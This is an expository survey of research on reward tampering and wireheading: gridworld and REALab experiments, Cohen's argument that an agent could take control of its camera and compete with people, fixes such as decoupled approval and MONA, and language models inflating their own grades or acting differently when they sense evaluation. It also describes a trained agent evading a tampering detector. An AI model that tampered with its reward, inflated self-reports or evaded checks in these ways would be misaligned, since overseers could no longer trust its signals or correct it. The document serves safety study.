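If an agent cannot cross-check its rewards, it can reduce the risk by maximising less. Everitt and colleagues use a form of quantilisation, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. The agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If high true rewards are common enough, setting δ to 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|) guarantees that

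$$\text{average regret} \le 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt, which makes δ about 0.968. Under the paper's assumption about high rewards, at least 3.2% of states have a true reward of at least δ. Corrupt states can then make up at most about 3.2% of the list. The agent therefore gets a true reward of at least 0.968 with probability at least 0.968, so its regret is at most about 0.06.

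The researchers tested this in a small gridworld. Some goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Other tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.657 | 0.111 |
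| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile even though it acted at random in 10% of steps, so random exploration does not give the same protection. The quantilisers' true rewards varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because each agent picks one tile per run and sometimes picks the corrupt one.

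### Does reward stand for the world or for the signal?

The quantiliser does not reason about where its reward comes from. A more capable agent might, and Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that it could conclude that the reward does not represent anything beyond itself. Michael Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

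In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which reward is the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which reward is the number the camera sees. Both models fit the agent's experience perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

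The agent can test the two models by holding up a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No similar test can refute the proximal model, because the agent only receives what the camera sends. The agent then does best by controlling what the camera sees and making sure that nobody can interfere.

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen grants that some of them can fail.

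| Assumption | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | An agent with one narrow task that it can do without such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that its designers have deliberately built to plan differently |
| It does not consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | A chess program, for which a world containing only chess is much simpler than one containing a computer that runs chess |
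| Testing the two models costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its actions are varied enough to make it possible to take control of its reward | An agent that can only send text to an operator who is sealed in with it until the task ends |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent no more capable than the people trying to stop it |

If all six assumptions hold, Cohen expects the agent to try to take over the world, because people would shut it down if they caught it doing anything less. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen adds that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera, so it would compete with people for energy.

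One of the podcast's hosts asked whether designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that this message would also be a signal. If the designers pressed a button to cancel a reward, the proximal model would become "reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button". This model is a little more complicated than the original proximal model, so enough such steps might make the agent favour the distal model from the start. Cohen considers that worth investigating.

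Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. From watching people act, the agent could infer that they want good outcomes. It could also infer that they want a record of their behaviour to enter its computer, because their actions reliably cause that. Value reinforcement learning avoids the problem only if the designers exclude every such goal from the candidates.

### An agent that assumes the worst

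An agent does not have to settle what its reward stands for if it is too cautious to run the test. Two years before the magic box argument appeared, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent of this kind. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed share β of its beliefs. Then it chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

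$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here *M*<sub>β</sub> is the set of models the agent has kept, and *V* is the expected future reward of policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cleaning robot gives probability 0.9 to a model in which covering its lens earns 1 per minute, and probability 0.1 to a model in which it earns 0. Cleaning earns 0.6 in both. An ordinary agent covers the lens, for an expected reward of 0.9. With β = 0.95, the robot has to keep both models. Covering the lens then earns 0 in the worst case, so the robot cleans. With β = 0.8, it would keep only the more probable model and cover the lens.

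Such an agent would hardly explore on its own, so it can ask a mentor, who may be a person, to act for it. It asks when its worst-case estimate of its own reward is 0, or when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that for any event in a class chosen in advance, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to know which of these events to worry about.

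These proofs assume that the agent's models include the true world. The exact calculation is also intractable. The last guarantee covers only events that have never happened. If the robot's owner had once covered the lens while dusting, the guarantee would no longer rule out the robot covering it too.

Cohen raises a related problem for quantilisers that imitate people. One version samples from the best trillionth of what a person might do. If its model of people gives a bizarre plan a one-in-a-million chance, merely because the plan can't be ruled out, the quantiliser may well choose it.

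### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner questions a premise of the whole argument in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea summarised his objection by saying that training is more like breeding from the best dog in each litter than giving a dog treats. Reward determines which behaviour survives, but the dogs don't have to learn that anyone is selecting them, or want to be selected.

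Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to find out what its goal is while it works. An agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only if it watches the score and treats it as evidence about what to do. It can then interfere with its observations of the score. Cohen accepts that a chess program may simply "want" to win at chess, but describes this as a very strong bias towards one theory of where reward comes from. On this view, the disagreement is partly about words, and the factual question is how strong such biases will be in more general agents.

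Humans seem to be a counterexample, since evolution selected them for having descendants but few pursue that goal directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on real lives. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined situations before they occur.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how an agent might or might not come to want reward. His agents plan with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of how good each outcome is. They rely on that estimate because they cannot look up the reward of an imagined future. When a reward differs from the prediction, an update rule changes the estimated value of whatever the agent was thinking about at that moment.

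The reward signal could be one of those things, but Byrnes gives two reasons why it might not gain much value. The update may mainly favour thoughts that come slightly before the reward. And once the agent predicts a reward correctly, there is no prediction error left to cause an update. For example, a child who has learned that sweets are good may later learn that sweets cause certain signals in the brain. This does not make the child want the signals, because the idea of sweets already predicts the reward.

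Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which competes with an agent's other desires, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. Nearly all humans appear to have at most the weak kind. Byrnes writes that a robot "might or might not" want to seize the remote control that sets its reward.

By this account, an agent could carry out Cohen's test, learn that its reward follows the camera, and still care about the box. Its goals depend on its past updates, and learning a fact about reward does not change those updates. But if the test produced an unexpectedly high reward, the next update could make tampering more attractive. The Q-learning agent in the 2017 gridworld had no concept of reward, yet it learned to stay on the corrupt tile after reaching it through exploration. The dispute therefore matters most for agents that have never been rewarded for tampering and would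 have to work out that it increases their reward.

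## Gridworld tests of tampering and of the fixes

An agent with a model of its world can work out, without ever having tampered, that tampering would increase its reward. *AIXIjs*, a thesis by John Aslanides with software that runs in a web browser, demonstrates this in a small maze of tiles. The agent looks for a dispenser, a tile that often gives a reward. It knows the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser is. Another tile, coloured blue, alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward is about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number that the programming language can safely handle.

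The agent approximates AIXI by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. In the demonstration, it plans six steps ahead. At first it searches for the dispenser as usual. Once the blue tile is within six steps, it goes straight there instead. From then on, every action gives the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

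The agent had never stood on the blue tile, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. In Ring and Orseau's terms, the agent was certain that its delusion box worked. The demonstration therefore cannot show whether an agent would discover such a tile for itself.

The reward is also so large that it more or less decides the result in advance. If the planner simulates 600 futures, the default in the thesis's planning tests, a single future that reaches the tile raises the average by more than 10<sup>13</sup>. Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational choice here, and offers the demonstration only as an illustration.

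### Four versions of the blue tile

Majha and colleagues used this demonstration for the reward signal, the first of their six points, and wrote new versions of the tile for the next three. One version replaces the reward function with one that gives every state the maximum reward. Another replaces all later observations, so that the agent seems to be surrounded by gold wherever it goes. The last rewrites the observation function so that every tile appears to contain gold. The grids were 7 to 20 tiles on each side, and the agent received a small penalty for moving and a large one for bumping into a wall.

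The agents wireheaded in all four versions. Those with a long enough planning horizon did so consistently, but weaker planners sometimes missed the opportunity. The paper does not report the number of runs or how often the weaker planners did not wirehead.

The horizon's large effect is a little surprising, because *AIXIjs* found that changing the horizon had little effect on an agent looking for an ordinary dispenser. With four possible moves, there are about 4,000 six-step plans and a million ten-step plans, so a planner that looks further ahead needs many more simulations. The blue tile may be an exception because its reward is so large that the planner only has to find it once by chance.

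These runs confirm that a planner with a correct model tampers when tampering yields far more reward than anything else. A more interesting prediction from the causal diagrams is that an agent whose reward comes directly from the state of the world will ignore a tile that only fakes its observations, but Majha and colleagues report no run that tests this.

They also report no run for the two belief points, 5 and 6, so their experiments did not test the belief-based fix at all.

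### Rocks, diamonds and reward switches

The two rocks-and-diamonds worlds of Everitt and colleagues cover more of the fixes, but the paper only describes what an optimal agent of each type would do, which follows from the rules of each world and the agent's objective. It does not train any agents.

In the first world, the one with the mistaken reward for rocks, two numbers set the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area:

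$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in goal area} + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in goal area}$$

The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the signs reversed. Each number has its own tile, and stepping on it switches the number between −1 and +1. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets both numbers correctly.

The map has one diamond and two rocks. The table shows what each optimal agent does and the reward it would get per step if it could push everything it wanted into the goal area. These rewards are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

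| Agent | Behaviour | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Switches both numbers to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

By the designers' standard, the agent that protects its faulty reward function does even worse than the one that rewrites it.

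The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the map's layout. The user stands next to the starting position, on the way to the rocks and the diamond, so the agent gets the correction without looking for it. The agent has no reason to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent could go on gathering rocks.

In the second world, fake diamonds stick to the agent's view. The conclusion that a belief-based reward can work there is also derived rather than tested. The paper includes neither a trained predictor for this world nor a reward function that would read the predictor's beliefs.

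### Trained agents and the bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already tested neural networks under a similar incentive. In its small environments, the agent sees its reward, while the researchers also keep a hidden score for what they actually want.

In the tomato-watering environment, the agent waters plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered, and the hidden score is the number that are actually watered. When the agent stands on the tile containing a bucket, the bucket is over its head and every tomato looks watered.

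Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each: Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts the agent's policy directly. They ran each with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter. Both algorithms learned to get a high reward by using the bucket, but did badly on the hidden score. Unlike the agent in *AIXIjs*, these agents had no model of what the tile did. They came across it while exploring and learned from the reward.

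Leike and colleagues admit that the test may seem unfair, and ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler. An agent with a model could find out by taking the bucket off. A tomato left alone for 30 steps has about a 40% chance of staying wet, so an agent that removed the bucket after 30 steps would see many dry plants, whereas a sprinkler would have kept them wet. But learning the difference does not help if the agent's reward still comes from what it sees.

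Another environment in the set tests self-modification. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 at every step. On the way it can drink whisky for an extra 5, but it then acts at random 90% of the time. Drinking is therefore worthwhile only if it delays the gold by fewer than five steps, and the delay is usually much longer.

Rainbow learned to drink the whisky. With the SARSA update in place of its Q-learning update, it learned to walk around the flask. This fits the two formulas, since only SARSA takes account of the stumbling. Rainbow's choice is a trained example of the harm that a TI-ignoring agent can do to itself, although the whisky changes the agent's policy and not its beliefs.

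### A reward made of blocks

In these gridworlds, the tampering happens on a special tile that a programmer put there. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tried to make tampering a more natural part of the world. They describe a simulated 3D environment where the reward is the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor. There is no separate reward channel. At each step, the software moves one block to record the new reward, and the agent reads the distance. The agent can also push the blocks or carry them off.

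If the agent moves the block that the software repositions, the reward is wrong only until the next step, but if it moves the other block, the base, every later reward is wrong too. This resembles the difference between overwriting the reward signal and replacing the reward function.

The researchers can measure tampering here by comparing the number the software wrote with the number the agent read. This measure does not distinguish deliberate tampering from clumsiness, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

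In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a fix in this environment. The agent learns from a supervisor's approval of individual actions, and each approval score takes the action's long-term effects into account. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

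Suppose, for example, that the cleaning robot chooses between cleaning and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor gives cleaning a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. If the robot asks about the action it is carrying out, it sees 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering. If the question is independent of the action, half the answers include the extra 10, whichever action the robot asked about. The average scores are 6 for cleaning and 5 for tampering, so the robot still learns to clean.

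Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if tampering shifts all the answers at a given step by the same amount, but they point out that many realistic kinds of tampering don't do this. If tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, the averages in the example would be 1 for cleaning and 5 for tampering, and the fix would fail.

In the test, the agents had to collect small apples and then unlock a door to reach a big one. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed numbers ever differed by more than 10.

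| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

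The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents matched that rate. Most results are averages of only two training runs, but the differences between the standard agents and the rest are very large.

The approval signal came from a network trained on the true reward, so the test shows what happens when the supervisor judges well and only the channel is vulnerable.

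Even without decoupling, approval removed much of the tampering. These agents maximise the approval of each action separately, so they have no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. They still grabbed a block if they passed one while collecting apples.

The detector result is relevant to belief-based rewards because a reward function that reads beliefs could also have blind spots. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that was not used in its training. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent with the detector as part of its reward. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Catching all of the first agent's tampering did not mean that the detector would work on an agent that gained reward from its mistakes.

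### Blocking the supervisor's camera

*MONA* (2025) returned to gridworlds with a camera. Its agent has to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. If the agent first blocks the camera, it avoids a penalty and can score twice. The camera belongs to the supervisor, so the agent can still see after blocking it, which gives the agent more incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that shares its camera with the reward function may avoid tampering because it needs the picture itself.

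MONA trains the agent to look only a few steps ahead and rewards it with the approval of a supervisor who considers the longer-term consequences. Blocking the camera takes several steps and increases reward only later, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to begin unless the supervisor approves of the first steps.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the experiment on a 4×4 board with a limit of 50 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with a perfect supervisor in none. But the quality of the supervisor matters a lot. In the original experiments, agents with no foresight from the supervisor needed a longer planning horizon to do the task at all. Agents with very noisy approval tampered more than agents with none.

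The short horizon does not prevent tampering that takes a single step, as when approval agents in REALab grabbed nearby blocks.

### Judging new experience by present values

None of these fixes uses the agent's own model to judge its future. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closer to this by adapting current-model evaluation to agents that learn by trial and error.

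Such an agent stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly, so one rewarding accident can change what it wants. The method treats each surprising experience as a proposed change to the agent:

1. The agent compares the reward it has just received with the one its learned reward model predicted. If they are close, it stores the experience as usual.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on the old experiences plus the new one, and the other on the old experiences alone.
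3. It simulates how each copy would behave, and scores both with its present reward model and value estimates.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second.

One test uses a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. The agent does not expect the first +10. A copy of the agent that learns from this experience starts to collect rocks, but the agent's current reward model still gives each rock −1, so the agent discards the experience.

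If the scores are always within ε of the true values, the method can't accept an experience that makes the trained copy worse by more than 2ε, because each of the two scores can be wrong by at most ε. This proof doesn't show how to get accurate scores. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agents in safe versions, without the switch or the bucket. In the one environment where they varied this training, an agent that had none tampered like an ordinary learner, while 300 steps were enough to prevent tampering in all ten runs.

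With the safe training, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in four gridworlds and three simulated-robot tasks, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaw. But a simpler method, which kept the reward model from the safe training and never updated it, also did well in five of the seven tasks. Comparing two copies made a difference only where that model had errors.

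The timing of the check mattered. In one variant, the agent compared its policy before and after every learning step. This did not reliably prevent tampering, because by the time the policy visibly changed, the value estimates and the reward model already gave the new behaviour higher scores. A rule that scores the future by present values can fail when ordinary learning gradually corrupts those values.

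The tomato-watering result is the most relevant to belief-based rewards. The method prevented the agent from using the bucket only when the simulations ran on a model that tracked the real tomatoes, and Opryshko and colleagues supplied that model. The result therefore supports the claim that an agent will leave the bucket alone if it scores futures with such a model, but it does not show whether an agent can learn one. In a simpler world the method did work with a learned model, but the trap there was a false reward rather than a false observation.

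### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer tested an agent that can edit an internal state on which its reward depends. The state consists of three "needs" (to explore, to pick things up and to open doors) rather than a belief about the world. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows over time and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. The reward for satisfying the needs is the fall in *D*, the sum of their squares. The agent also gets a reward for completing the task, which in the main test is to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

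One extra action sets all three needs to 0. This looks like a fairly harmless kind of wireheading because the possible gain is limited. If *D<sub>t</sub>* is the value at step *t*, the rewards over an episode of *T* steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

All three needs start at 0.5, so *D*<sub>0</sub> is 0.75, and the agent can never collect more than that from its needs. Completing the task quickly adds almost 1. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, a plan that pressed the reset once or twice and also reached the goal earned at least 1.46. An ideal agent would therefore do some wireheading and still complete the task.

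The trained agents did not. They learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Even an agent with no needs learned the task more often than one that could reset its needs, in 11 of 20 runs compared with 1 under the same settings.

The trained agents pressed the reset between 6% and 27% of the time, depending on the settings. An agent that chose randomly among its seven actions would press it 14% of the time, so it would be misleading to call the trained agents addicted to it. Most of their other behaviour was also close to random. Metoyer interprets this to mean that the agents never learned the task, which is perhaps the more informative result for designers. The easy reward kept their needs low, and they earned less than half of what they could have.

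Penalizing the agent for each reset solved the problem in this environment. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20. Designers can apply such a penalty only if they know which action is the tampering.

The arguments from causal diagrams and optimal policies concern what an agent has reason to do, but the agents in this experiment had good reason to do the task and still failed. An agent that can edit its belief-based reward could fail in the same way, even if editing gains it very little.

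### A test for belief tampering

None of the experiments above lets an agent overwrite a belief about the world that determines its reward. *AIXIjs* has most of the parts for such a test. Its agents store the probability that each tile contains the dispenser, and the display colours each tile according to that probability. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The cleaning robot moves on a 7×7 grid. Four of the tiles each have a 0.5 chance of being dirty, and the robot cleans a tile by stepping on it. Its memory holds a belief map with the probability of dirt on every tile. The reward at each step is minus the sum of these probabilities. This reward is linear in the robot's beliefs, so its shape gives the robot no reason to seek or avoid information. A blue tile sets every probability in the map to 0 but leaves the dirt where it is. The robot has a correct model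 of what the blue tile does.

Two robots have the same map, model and planner, and differ only in how they score an imagined future. The first uses the belief map it predicts its memory will contain. The second uses its present map, updated for the imagined actions and observations but not for what the blue tile would write. Suppose each robot has ten steps, is two steps from the blue tile, and can reach the four dirty tiles at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8.

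| Plan | Score from the predicted memory | Score from the present model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all four tiles | −8 | −8 |
| Go to the blue tile and wait | −2 | −20 |

The first robot should go to the blue tile and the second should clean. The experimenter would record the actual dirt on the floor as well as the reward. An identical-looking blue tile that does nothing would show how often the robots step on a blue tile by accident.

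| Robots that seek out the blue tile | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the first | The scoring rule makes the difference, at least for a planner with a correct model |
| Neither | The planner missed the opportunity, so the run says nothing about the rules |
| Both | The contents of memory are leaking into the second robot's imagined maps, or its model treats the blue tile as a way to clean |
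| Only the second | The program does not implement the two rules as described |

If neither robot goes to the tile, the experimenter could put a large ordinary reward in the same place. If the planner doesn't find that reward either, it is too weak for the test.

A second map could put the blue tile on the shortest route between two dirty tiles, where it would act like the loose cable that a TI-ignoring robot may brush against. A TI-ignoring version of the second robot would walk across the tile, and a TI-considering version would go round it. A visit to the blue tile on this map would therefore not be evidence of a motive to tamper.

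With a hand-written model, the expected result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, as it did in the *AIXIjs* demonstration. A run would mainly show that a program can keep the two scoring rules separate. Testing robots that build their own models from records of earlier random walks around the grid would be more informative.

The result could then depend on what those records contain. If a robot learns to predict its own stored maps, it will find that they always show a clean floor after a visit to the blue tile. Its present model would then predict that visiting the tile cleans the floor, and the second robot would go there even though its scoring rule was working as intended. If the robot instead learns to predict what it will see when it next steps on each tile, the records will show that the dirt was still there. Training one robot on each kind of record would test whether an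 agent can learn the sort of model that Opryshko and colleagues had to supply by hand.

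## Language models that control their own grades

A language model that grades its own work can raise its grade just by writing a higher number, whereas a gridworld agent has to reach a tile or a block before it can change its reward. Some training methods already use self-evaluation. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and developers train it on the results. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting asked what happens if the grade a model gives itself becomes its reward.

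### When setting the grade beats doing the task

The formal model is a POMDP in which the reward depends only on the agent's observation, while the designers care about the true state. An action is "task-focused" if it affects the observation only by changing the state. Cleaning the floor is task-focused, but covering the lens is not, because it changes the observation directly.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the result needs three conditions:

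- some action *a<sub>w</sub>* gives an expected reward of 1 in every state;
- no task-focused action gives an expected reward above *r*<sub>task</sub>, which is less than 1;
- *a<sub>w</sub>* is always available.

Under these conditions, *a<sub>w</sub>* is strictly better than any task-focused action, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Repeating *a<sub>w</sub>* forever earns 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that any policy can earn. An agent that spends one step on the task gets at most *r*<sub>task</sub> for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

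$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

Suppose covering the lens gives the cleaning robot a reward of 1 per minute, cleaning gives at most 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Covering the lens forever is worth 10. A minute of cleaning followed by the best possible future is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8.

This agrees with Ring and Orseau's threshold for the delusion box, *P* > 1/(2 − *r*). If the agent is certain that the box works, *P* is 1, which exceeds the threshold whenever honest work earns less than the maximum reward.

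The third condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose the robot's owner switches it off for good if they find the lens covered. Tampering gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards, while steady cleaning is worth up to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The result does not apply to this robot, because it cannot cover its lens again once it is off.

Africa and Ting treat each action of a language model as a pair, an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, with the grade as the reward. A grade of 1 is always the best choice, so the model should inflate its grades. This doesn't imply that its answers will be bad, because a correct answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1.

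### Three ways to use a self-grade

Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The first two tasks have correct answers. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which is based on how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

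| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so a difference in grades between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average and makes the model's output more likely if the reward was above that average. Because the output includes both the answer and the grade, a bad summary that happened to receive a high grade in the Selfgrade condition would become more likely, as would the high grade. Once nearly every grade is at the maximum, rewards barely differ from the average, and the model has little left to learn from.

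When Llama set its own reward on the summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so more than half of the inflation was present without any incentive. Some of that may come from a difference in scale between grades and accuracy, because even a good one-sentence summary shares only some of its words with the reference. An honest high grade for such a summary would therefore count as inflated.

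On sentiment, grade inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade did not set the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative on both sentiment and arithmetic. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while still inflating its grades. Mistral's result fits the formal argument, in which a model has no incentive to answer badly.

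Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarisation because a model that expects a low honest score has more to gain from a guaranteed high one. The way inflation is measured may also explain part of the pattern. Grades cannot exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate its grade by up to 0.95, but a model with an accuracy of 0.75 can inflate it by at most 0.25. The lower inflation on sentiment therefore does not necessarily mean that the models graded themselves more honestly on that task.

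### What ignoring the grade leaves unsolved

In the Honest condition, the model still produces a grade, but the grade doesn't affect the reward. Reward and accuracy stayed correlated in this condition, and the extra inflation disappeared. Africa and Ting call this "decoupling", which differs from Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval, where the agent asks about a different action from the one it carries out. The fix requires an outside score, but developers use self-evaluation partly because good outside scores are expensive or unavailable. In those cases, there may be nothing to replace the grade with.

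The researchers also fear that decoupling will not be enough for a model that understands its situation. People may use its grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it, or what to train it on next. A model that cared about those decisions could inflate its grades to influence them, even if the grades had no effect on its reward. The cleaning robot had the same kind of motive when it wrote "certainly dirty" into its memory to get its owner to clean the room.

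Africa and Ting acknowledge that testing two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters cannot settle whether this will happen. Newer models do behave differently when they think someone is measuring them, which is one of the ingredients. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

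Anthropic's audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) says in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Neither test involved a model grading itself.

### The old gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned Leike and colleagues' nine gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. Five of the nine have a hidden score that differs from the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao label only the tomato environment as tampering. The other labels in the last column come from applying the definitions of tampering and specification gaming to their descriptions.

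| Environment | What the designers do not want | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | Standing under a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Tampering with the senses |
| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one arrow tile instead of completing laps | Specification gaming |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden short cut when no supervisor is there to penalise it | Specification gaming |
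| Sokoban | Pushing a box somewhere it cannot be recovered from | Specification gaming |
| Safe Interruptibility | Avoiding or disabling an off-switch | Neither, since the switch is not part of the reward machinery |

The visible reward is also the measure of safety in the other four environments, including the whisky task, where the agent can damage its own policy.

The researchers first tested four models from 2025 without any further training. Each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are the average scores for Tomato Watering:

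| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Highest possible (estimate) | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the bucket, but the evidence that the models were seeking reward is weak. The prompts showed the grid, the possible moves and a few recent steps, but did not describe the reward or the task. A model trying to make the tomatoes look watered could have stayed under the bucket and scored far more than 13. The models may have moved onto the bucket's tile by chance or mistaken it for something useful.

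Boat Race has a similar ambiguity. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. This earned it a visible reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by completing laps, so the loop was a poor way to earn even the visible reward. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the Thinking version's 48.42 without that instruction.

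Good scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on Safe Interruptibility because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the environment shut it down, it concluded that it had collected the object.

### Training makes the gap larger

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest. They trained on only four environments and left out Tomato Watering, so the training results concern specification gaming and robustness, not tampering.

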